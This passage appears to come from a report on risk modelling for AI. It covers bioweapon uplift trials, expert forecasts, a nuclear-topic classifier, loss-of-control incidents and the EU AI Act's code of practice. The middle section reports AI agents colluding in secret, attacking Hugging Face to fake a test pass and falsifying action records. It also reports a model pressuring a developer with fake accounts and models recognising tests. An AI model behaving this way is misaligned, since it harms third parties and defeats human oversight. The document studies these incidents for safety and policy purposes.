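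The government had asked for the absolute risk of an accident, but Gryphon could not calculate it. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explain that human error was the main source of risk and that hardly anyone had measured how often it occurred. In their model, a person was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. They found only one source of error rates from biological workplaces, a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota. They took most of the other rates from aerospace and nuclear power, much as Rasmussen's team had borrowed pump data from other industries. The United States had no comprehensive record of laboratory accidents and no count of its high-containment laboratories.

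Gryphon instead reported how many times riskier each modified virus was than a natural one. Such ratios can mislead because they can make a smaller increase in risk look worse than a larger one. Suppose one experiment raises the yearly chance of a pandemic from one in a billion to one in 100 million, and another raises it from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000. The first multiplies the risk by ten and the second only doubles it, but the second adds about 11,000 times as much risk. NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a working group's draft, treated increases of five to ten times as substantial and a doubling as probably within the margin of error.

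The choice of natural virus mattered too. Gryphon compared modified pandemic influenza with the 1918 strain, which is already so dangerous that no modification made it much worse. The working group pointed out that the same experiments might have seemed riskier if Gryphon had used a milder strain for comparison.

Gryphon had no way to estimate how often somebody would steal a virus, so it calculated how often a thief would have to infect a member of the public to create as much risk as all the laboratory accidents. It found that one such infection every 50 to 200 years would be enough, because a thief could infect people without anyone noticing, whereas a laboratory worker who catches a virus by accident is under medical monitoring and can go into isolation. This kind of break-even calculation would suit AI misuse, because it is easier to judge whether attacks happen more often than a stated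 rate than to estimate how often they happen.

Gryphon also assumed that the danger from a scientific method is already present once somebody has published it, even though some published methods take skill to use. This assumption suits AI less well, because an AI system that teaches the missing skills could make old papers more dangerous without revealing anything new.

In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, Klotz (2015) examined only the chapter on accidents and complained that critics had less than a month to comment on a thousand pages. The NSABB working group called the assessment comprehensive and objective, but noted that much of the critical information came from interviews and that readers could not judge their reliability.

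The assessment still influenced policy. The working group concluded that extra review before funding was needed only for the small subset of experiments that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The White House issued guidance in January 2017. Gryphon had also pressed for a national database of laboratory accidents and near misses, modelled on aviation's, and NSABB recommended one, but the guidance left it out. Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH official, told the Senate that American policies in this field each took years of consultation. This one took more than two years, and an AI developer would replace its models several times in that period.

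### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Most published estimates for AI come from surveys. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then revised the estimate for 13 scenarios in which AI had gained some ability, and for scenarios with safeguards. The table gives the median expert's answers.

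| Scenario | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several expert teams on a virology troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

In the last scenario, AI companies block jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and the law requires sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Together these measures remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The experts also assumed that leading models stay closed. But developers such as DeepSeek publish models for anyone to download, and another company's filters cannot stop people from misusing those models.

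According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the median expert's answers therefore put the risk at 1.5 per cent, up from 0.3 per cent. But an expert who imagines AI passing the test by early 2026 may also imagine faster progress in everything else, so the increase does not measure the effect of this ability alone.

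### Novices in the laboratory

The AI model o3 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The result did not show whether a beginner could use such knowledge in a laboratory.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested people new to biology on eight sets of computer-based biology problems and found that those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. Ten of the participants came from non-scientific fields and 47 had technical backgrounds.

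The largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had a very different result. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the usual misuse filters, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

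Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. AI may have helped with individual steps. In the AI group, 69 per cent grew human cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

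The trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but there were so few successes that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and split the work into separate tasks. An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, had ten participants, five in each group. With groups that small, a gap as large as four successes with AI and one without could arise by chance about one time in ten.

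*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) later revised the explanation for why AI had helped so little, using participants' conversations with the AI models and their laboratory notebooks. One task began with choosing materials and a method, which people could do entirely on a computer. The trial had recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but only 12 completed the task, so a lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate among those 29 was 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among the 56.

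The AI models often gave wrong advice at this stage, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make the same mistakes. Better advice would not necessarily bring everyone up to 41 per cent, because the people who chose correctly were probably more capable in other ways too. Still, repeating the trial with current models would probably show more uplift.

Developers have also begun to test whether AI can do the laboratory work itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can do alone. If AI could run automated equipment, an attacker's lack of manual skill would matter less, and a trial in which novices do everything by hand would underestimate the danger.

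### From a trial result to an annual risk

A trial like this helps risk modellers estimate how many people could make a pathogen. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models attacks by individuals or very small groups. The model starts with the number of people at three levels of training. It then applies the share who could make a virus, the share whom the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack starts an epidemic. A sixth factor gives the number of deaths. Righetti was also a senior author of the laboratory study, which is known as the Active Site trial.

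Without further help from AI, Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could make a virus and avoid being stopped. The results imply that each has roughly a one in 12 million chance of trying in a given year, and one attack in five becomes an epidemic:

89,000 × (1 / 12,000,000) × 0.2 = 0.0015, or 0.15 per cent a year.

Now suppose a trial finds that AI enables another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make influenza virus, and experts judge that it can also help to plan an attack. The number of capable people rises to about 981,000. On Righetti's estimates the newcomers are less likely to try than people with doctorates in laboratory biology, so the average chance falls to about one in 19 million:

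981,000 × (1 / 19,000,000) × 0.2 = 0.010, or 1 per cent a year.

Righetti's 90 per cent range for this figure runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the model gave medians of 0.1 per cent without the AI help and 0.6 per cent with it.

At face value, the Active Site result would leave the baseline unchanged. But a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between its two groups runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. A gain of 7 points would raise the estimate in Righetti's model most of the way to 1 per cent a year. A developer deciding whether to release an AI model would therefore need a much larger trial, or easier tasks that more people complete.

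In a second survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of participants would succeed with AI and 12 per cent without it. The virologists were furthest off, at 40 and 30 per cent. The forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. After they learned the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, though 30 of the 65 who answered again did not change theirs.

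If a future trial found success rates of 25 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without, the median would rise to 0.7 per cent. A fivefold uplift would therefore only about double the risk, partly because the total includes laboratory accidents, which are unrelated to novices.

The second panel's starting estimate of 0.3 per cent matched the first panel's baseline, even though AI had already passed the virology test that the first panel associated with a risk of 1.5 per cent. The panels had different members and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, so the surveys do not show that anyone changed their mind. Still, an analyst who had put 1.5 per cent into a risk model would have used a figure five times the second panel's median. Individual estimates varied far more than that, with the middle half ranging from 0.005 to 1 per cent.

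### What the nuclear agency and the developer each saw

Private researchers cannot run a comparable trial for nuclear weapons, because much of the knowledge needed to judge an AI model's answers is classified. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile, has therefore tested Anthropic's Claude models. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that President Biden had just told the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

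Anthropic, the NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmless and worrying ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs. Anthropic used the list to test the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts, and the NNSA checked the prompts' labels. This way, the agency could help without having to read customers' conversations or show Anthropic the weapons science behind the list.

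Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96 per cent accurate in preliminary tests, and now runs it on real conversations. A test with about 300 prompts is too small to reliably detect a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. But at that rate the classifier would flag 1,000 of every million harmless conversations, and staff would have to separate any real threats from these false alarms.

The classifier is a safeguard, but it could also show how many people ask for this kind of help, which is a missing input for risk models. The NNSA could compare that number with what intelligence agencies know about groups seeking weapons. Anthropic also planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build their own classifiers. Counts from several companies would give a better estimate of demand than one company's.

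In Britain, AISI has its own chemical and biological team. DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024), a government tender worth £950,000, sought a contractor to help develop the team's tests and support trials with human participants. The notice specified that all of AISI's biological research would be for peaceful applications. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that the team gives its findings directly to leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments. AISI publishes only some of these findings. In October, for example, it published a test of whether AI agents can rebuild specialised biology software from limited public information. If they can, withholding such software protects against misuse less than a risk model might assume.

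### The case for secrecy

A detailed model of a biological attack could help somebody plan one, since it shows where attackers usually fail. With evidence that a particular AI system solves one of those problems, they would also know which system to use. Before the trial's results came out, Hong and colleagues had experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assess the risks of publishing. The organisers of an earlier forecasting tournament with 169 participants were more cautious and asked for estimates of catastrophic pathogen risks without written reasons, because the reasons might contain dangerous ideas. As a result, readers could not tell a careful estimate from a guess.

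Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Reuel, Casper and colleagues (2024) argued that much of the research on AI and biological risk was speculative and not transparent enough. They wanted a sound account of how AI would lead to harm and a robust way to test it. Rodriguez and colleagues could correct the Active Site trial's count of people who had chosen the right materials only because they had the transcripts and notebooks. If Active Site had kept these to itself, risk modellers would still be putting too much weight on manual skill. The reanalysis required expert access to the records, but the records did not have to be public.

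Righetti's model is available as an online calculator, and anyone who disputes an input can change it. An intelligence agency with secret evidence about how many people would try to make a virus could enter its own figure and publish only the new total. Outsiders would have to trust the agency about that input, but they could still check the rest of the model.

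## Risk assessments of AI systems escaping human control

Models of cyber and biological attacks start by counting the people who might attack. This approach does not work when the danger is an AI system that acts against its developer's intentions and that the developer cannot stop or correct, because there is no outside attacker. Modellers also lack decades of accident records. A few companies hold most of the evidence, so outsiders depend on the companies' own reports and on reviewers the companies let in.

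### Tests that a model can recognise

An AI model is harder to test than a backup pump, which works much the same way in a drill as in an emergency. The model may notice that a situation is artificial and behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the limitations of its argument, because such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

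If a model would do something dangerous in 1 real situation in 100 and behaves the same way in tests, there is only a 5 per cent chance that 300 tests will miss the problem. If it recognises nine-tenths of the tests and behaves well in those, only 30 tests are informative, and the chance of missing the problem rises to 74 per cent. A tester who sees 300 clean results cannot tell from them whether the model recognised the tests.

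Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the model Claude Mythos 5 internet access and it took a series of unauthorised actions. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models detected that they were being tested. A risk modeller should lower the estimated probability of misbehaviour if better training explains the change, but if the models detected the test, the risk may be unchanged and the tests have become less useful.

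### Risk bands instead of failure rates

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to adapt methods for assessing reactor risk to this problem. AI models lack the separate parts that fault trees require, and they can fail in ways that no analyst has included in the tree. The paper compares such a model to a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

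The method starts with the system's traits instead of its parts. An assessor reviews what the system can do, what it knows, and which tools and accounts it can use. For each trait, the assessor traces paths to harm in society, including indirect ones where damage spreads from one institution to another. The assessor then picks a band for the likelihood and severity of each path, usually covering a factor of ten, and records the evidence and assumptions behind the choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

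Bands show uncertainty more honestly than precise figures, but they quickly become very wide when multiplied. In a hypothetical three-step path, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) gains access it should not have, monitoring misses this, and the agent does serious damage before anyone intervenes. If the bands are 1 to 10 per cent a year for the first step, 10 to 100 per cent for the second and 1 to 10 per cent for the third, the yearly risk is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. A regulator with a risk threshold of 1 in 10,000 could not tell whether the system exceeds it.

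The written assumptions may therefore be more useful than the totals. Wisakanto and colleagues designed the workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators, so a company and a government could each fill it in and see where they disagree. When something goes wrong, they can also check which assumptions were false.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a precursor

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is the best-documented precursor so far to AI systems escaping human control. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which agents try to exploit flaws in software. Some of the tasks were mistakenly made impossible to solve. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.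 About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could fake a pass. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task. They also researched ways to falsify the records of their actions because they expected an automated scorer to read them, although OpenAI had never set up such a check.

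Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to spend two days there, but after they asked how OpenAI had put the data together, it invited them back and gave them a much fuller set. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no fee, though it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. The three could not read all the material themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They could not run the main model involved.

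The investigation answered seven questions agreed with OpenAI, including what the agents did and whether they concealed it. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. It also stopped at 13 July, although OpenAI has acknowledged that agents compromised more of its own systems after that date. That later stage may be closer to a loss of control than the attack on Hugging Face was.

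These gaps prevent a precursor analysis like the NRC's for reactors, which requires knowing which safeguards failed and which held. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access the next day. If a safeguard stopped the agents, it might work again, but if they reached a time limit, OpenAI was lucky that they stopped when they did.

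Even so, the investigation gives modellers reason to drop several convenient assumptions.

| Assumption | What METR found | What a risk model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Agents act separately | Of 533 agents already on the message board, over 90 per cent quickly joined the attack | Treat agents that can communicate as a group |
| Each agent pursues its own score | Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others | Allow for cooperation at a cost |
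| Records show what an agent did | About 7 per cent of transcripts contained falsified actions, all on a small scale | Include the chance that monitoring relies on false records |
| The danger starts when customers get a model | The attack came from an internal test and involved an unreleased model | Start the event tree during development |

The first assumption affects the calculation most. If each of 700 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular weakness, there is about a 50 per cent chance that at least one will. The average number of agents able to use the weakness is 0.7 if they work separately, but about 350 if the first to find it tells the rest.

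The AI system attacked another company only to pass a test, so a risk model that includes only systems seeking power or survival would miss this path. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

### Counting precursors

Analysts also need to know how often such incidents happen, and companies have had trouble counting them. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. The company noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million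 transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The first count was therefore a quarter too low. The four incidents are also not independent. They all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error connected the models to the internet although they had been told they were in a simulation. This is another common-cause failure. Fixing the error removes that route to the internet, but doesn't show what the models would do if they had another.

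Before these incidents came to light, METR had studied the risk of agents operating without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot, and all four companies took part voluntarily. According to a summary by URIBurner (2026), its main finding was that agents could plausibly start a small rogue operation, but not one that would be hard to shut down. The Hugging Face attack is broadly consistent with this because it ended within days, although it involved 700 agents, which is a lot for a small operation.

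### Anthropic's claim of low risk

Anthropic published its first report on this kind of risk, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), in October 2025. The company described the report as practice for possible future obligations under its own safety policy, and rated the risk very low but not negligible. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating to "low". It attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

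The August report bases its argument on eight main claims about misalignment, meaning that a model has aims or habits its developer did not intend. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, knowledge of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. Based on any one of these alone, it calls such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

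Combining weaker arguments into a strong one is reasonable if they are independent. If a reader starts at even odds that a model is misaligned, and each argument divides those odds by four, four independent arguments bring the probability down to 0.4 per cent. But if all four rely on misalignment showing up in tests, they may amount to a single argument, which leaves the probability at 20 per cent. The report's verbal ratings make it hard to tell how much overlap Anthropic has allowed for.

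METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

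Good safeguards might protect against next year's model too, but the agreement rests on current models' limited ability, which stops being reassuring as soon as models improve. The review therefore supports a low estimate for July 2026 but provides little evidence about 2027.

After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone modelling the risk from the published evidence alone would therefore have overestimated an important safeguard. METR reports that its staff found new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring when they spent three weeks attacking it in the spring, and in OpenAI's when they did the same with Redwood Research in the autumn.

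Jurkovic and colleagues also doubted that their own method would detect a higher risk. The review was "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Suppose such a review would find the risk low 95 per cent of the time when it is low, and 60 per cent of the time when it is high. Someone who initially thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the risk was high should lower that estimate only to about 14 per cent after a review that finds the risk low.

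Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review, but made no redactions. After that review, on 15 October, it announced that six METR staff would get almost the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬 (Akinai), 2026), an article on a Japanese news site. Anthropic gave up any veto over the METR staff's risk analysis.

### AI that speeds up AI research

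If AI systems' limited abilities are the main protection, how fast those abilities grow matters. AI that speeds up AI research leaves developers less time to notice a problem before the next model arrives. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for this at twice the pace of progress before AI contributed.

In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. METR got far more access for its next assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and test scores.

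They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times on an index that combines many test scores, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate was only 1.4 times when they used models from all developers. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

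Outsiders can examine the index but not most of the other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) says the redacted material included the analysis of what might slow further acceleration, which a forecaster would especially want.

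Anthropic said the redacted details could speed up other AI developers. That reason is self-serving, but it is also a sound safety argument, because publishing ways to accelerate research could increase the risk under study. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

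A second reader can also help on smaller points. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain and allowed that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold.

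Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI responded to its own incidents by pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, in August while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In November, the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Its earlier policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, had covered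 internal use only in some cases, and the Hugging Face attack came from an internal test.

A safety case starts from the conclusion that a system is safe enough and sets out what must be true for that conclusion to hold, whereas a risk model starts from the hazard. Anthropic's chain of claims is closer to a safety case.

A safety case suits a decision about whether to go ahead, because a reviewer can challenge each claim in turn. If a case needs ten claims and the developer is 95 per cent sure of each, there is about a 60 per cent chance that all ten are true, assuming the errors are independent. If one is false, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, though disaster won't necessarily follow. The developer needs a risk model to work out how much greater the danger is, or whether better monitoring would reduce it more than stronger isolation.

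Safety cases also encourage their writers to look for evidence for the conclusion they want. A risk modeller can be just as biased, but has to put a number on each path, and outsiders can later compare some of those numbers with actual incidents. Both methods fail if nobody thinks of the right scenario. A safety case for ExploitGym based on the assumption that every agent was isolated could have been logically valid and still missed the attack.

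### Reviews without a government

Outside reviewers have been useful and quick. METR agreed terms with OpenAI 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and published its findings four weeks later. Anthropic discovered its fourth incident only because it was preparing transcripts for METR. Without METR, the public would also know much less about the weakness of Anthropic's monitoring and the speed of its research.

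But these reviews depend on the companies' goodwill. METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators influenced some decisions in drafting and redacting its report on OpenAI, although it stood by its conclusions. A developer that expects embarrassing findings can refuse to take part. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would work, but OpenAI's terms excluded both questions.

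When Anthropic redacts the evidence behind METR's conclusions, other experts also cannot check whether METR interpreted it correctly. Giving more private organisations access would help, but each one would be another target for thieves. Attackers stole an access key for public AI models from METR earlier in 2026, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

A government could compare evidence from rival companies and supply what it knows about the damage an uncontrolled AI system could do to power grids or military networks. It could also require a company to act on a bad result, which METR cannot do. Only inviting companies to take part would not achieve much of this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined a Senate subcommittee's request to testify about the attack, according to its chairman (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI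 Hack*).

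## The European Union's duty to model systemic risk

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess these risks. The European Commission has had the power since August 2026 to demand their evidence, test their models and fine them. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, is also paying for its own risk models.

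### From the Act to Measure 3.3

According to CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre, Article 55 of the Act requires these developers to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks (as the Act defines them), track and report serious incidents, and keep their models secure. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to fall under these duties if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

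The Act doesn't explain how to assess a risk, so the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice, which it published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. CSET expected regulators to presume that companies following the code comply. But under the code's stated objectives, as reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online copy, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI backed the code that July, and Meta announced it would not sign. Jan and Charbel (2025), two advocates of better risk modelling, wrote later that year that many leading developers had signed.

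The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers these risks, sets out what a signatory must do before it puts a model on the EU market.

| Step | What the company must do | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks (Measure 2.1) | Always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Which other risks qualify |
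| Write scenarios (2.2) | Develop scenarios for each risk | How many, and in how much detail |
| Model the risk (3.3) | Use at least "state-of-the-art" methods to work out the paths to harm | Which methods those are |
| Estimate the risk (3.4) | Estimate the probability and severity of harm | Whether to use numbers or words |
| Decide (4.1 and 4.2) | Compare the risk with criteria set in advance, add a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | How much risk is acceptable |
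| Report (7.1 to 7.7) | Send the AI Office a report on the model, including the results of the risk modelling | How to present the results |

These steps cover all three of Kaplan and Garrick's questions. CSET judged that the chapter went far beyond what companies were doing in 2025. The right-hand column shows how much a company can still decide alone. An AI developer writes its own scenarios and sets its own pass mark, whereas in a bank stress test the supervisor sets both the recession scenario and the minimum capital.

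The option to estimate in words matters most when risks are combined. One of the code's examples of an acceptable estimate is "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high". Suppose a company finds ten independent risks and rates each one unlikely. The chance that at least one of them happens in a year is about 1 per cent if "unlikely" means 1 in 1,000 a year, but about 40 per cent if it means 1 in 20. The code requires the company to decide whether its overall risk is acceptable, which it could not sensibly do without knowing which probability it meant.

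The estimate may also have little influence on the decision. For the four compulsory risks, a company must define its criteria as tiers of model capability, and it may add risk estimates. If a model's users grow from 10 million to 100 million and the same share attempt misuse, there will be ten times as many attempts, but the model can stay in the same tier. CSET defends the tiers, arguing that a company that has to fix them in advance can't quietly relax them just before a release. A company can still revise them, but it must record how and why, and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days.

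### What companies have published

In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight developers' safety frameworks with the code. A framework sets out a company's general policy for managing large-scale risks. The institute found none from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The table summarises the other five.

| Company | Main risks covered | Paths from AI to harm |
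|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN weapons; AI that does AI research; cyberattacks under review | Describes mapping attackers, routes and harms, but lists no scenarios |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Requires a causal path before it tracks a risk, but lists no scenarios |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research; misalignment, as an exploratory topic | Defines risk modelling as analysing the main foreseeable paths, but lists no scenarios |
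| Meta | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Includes scenarios, described in words |
| xAI | Malicious use; loss of control | Names five critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, but does not join them into scenarios |

As the institute describes them, none of the five sets out causal scenarios with probabilities. Meta, which had refused to sign the code, came closest on scenarios. OpenAI and xAI use numbers to define how much harm counts as severe or catastrophic, but not to estimate how likely it is. OpenAI, for example, sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

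Some companies also left out risks that the code requires them to cover. Anthropic decided that highly persuasive AI was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. The code, however, invokes the precautionary principle when there is too little data for a complete assessment.

However, these frameworks are only partial evidence of the companies' risk modelling. They date from 2025, and under the code the results of risk modelling go in reports on individual models, which companies send to the AI Office. Companies publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risk. They may therefore have detailed risk models that they share only with the AI Office.

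Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 gives some idea of what such a document can look like. Its verbal ratings would satisfy the code, although they don't show which step contributes most to the risk.

### Who decides what is state of the art?

Measure 3.3 does not specify a method for modelling risk. Jan and Charbel see this as an opportunity, because researchers outside the companies can raise the standard by publishing better methods. A rule that listed the best methods of July 2025 would have left out SaferAI's six-step method for cyber risks, which was published that December. Jan and Charbel also expect risk models to improve other parts of the code, because a company that knows which step limits an attacker can design a test for that step.

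But they admit that the state of the art has severe flaws. They searched the literature and found fewer than ten papers that model catastrophic risks from the most capable AI. They also cite a survey in which experts and skilled forecasters disagreed about the risk by a factor of about 100. With so little agreement, a company can defend almost any method as the best available.

The code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as what developers accept as best. A company that copies its rivals therefore falls short of the standard, but the definition does not establish how far beyond them it must go. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus, which suggests that the experts could not settle this either.

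The code allows companies to use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk, and somebody still has to decide which published method is better. Jan and Charbel therefore overstate the requirement when they argue that, in theory, companies would have to adopt a better method once somebody published it. Companies must keep a written justification for their choice of method and show it to the AI Office on request, so the standard will depend on how often the office asks and what it rejects. If the office rarely asks, companies can choose the interpretation that suits them, as American reactor operators could when the NRC left "vulnerabilities" undefined.

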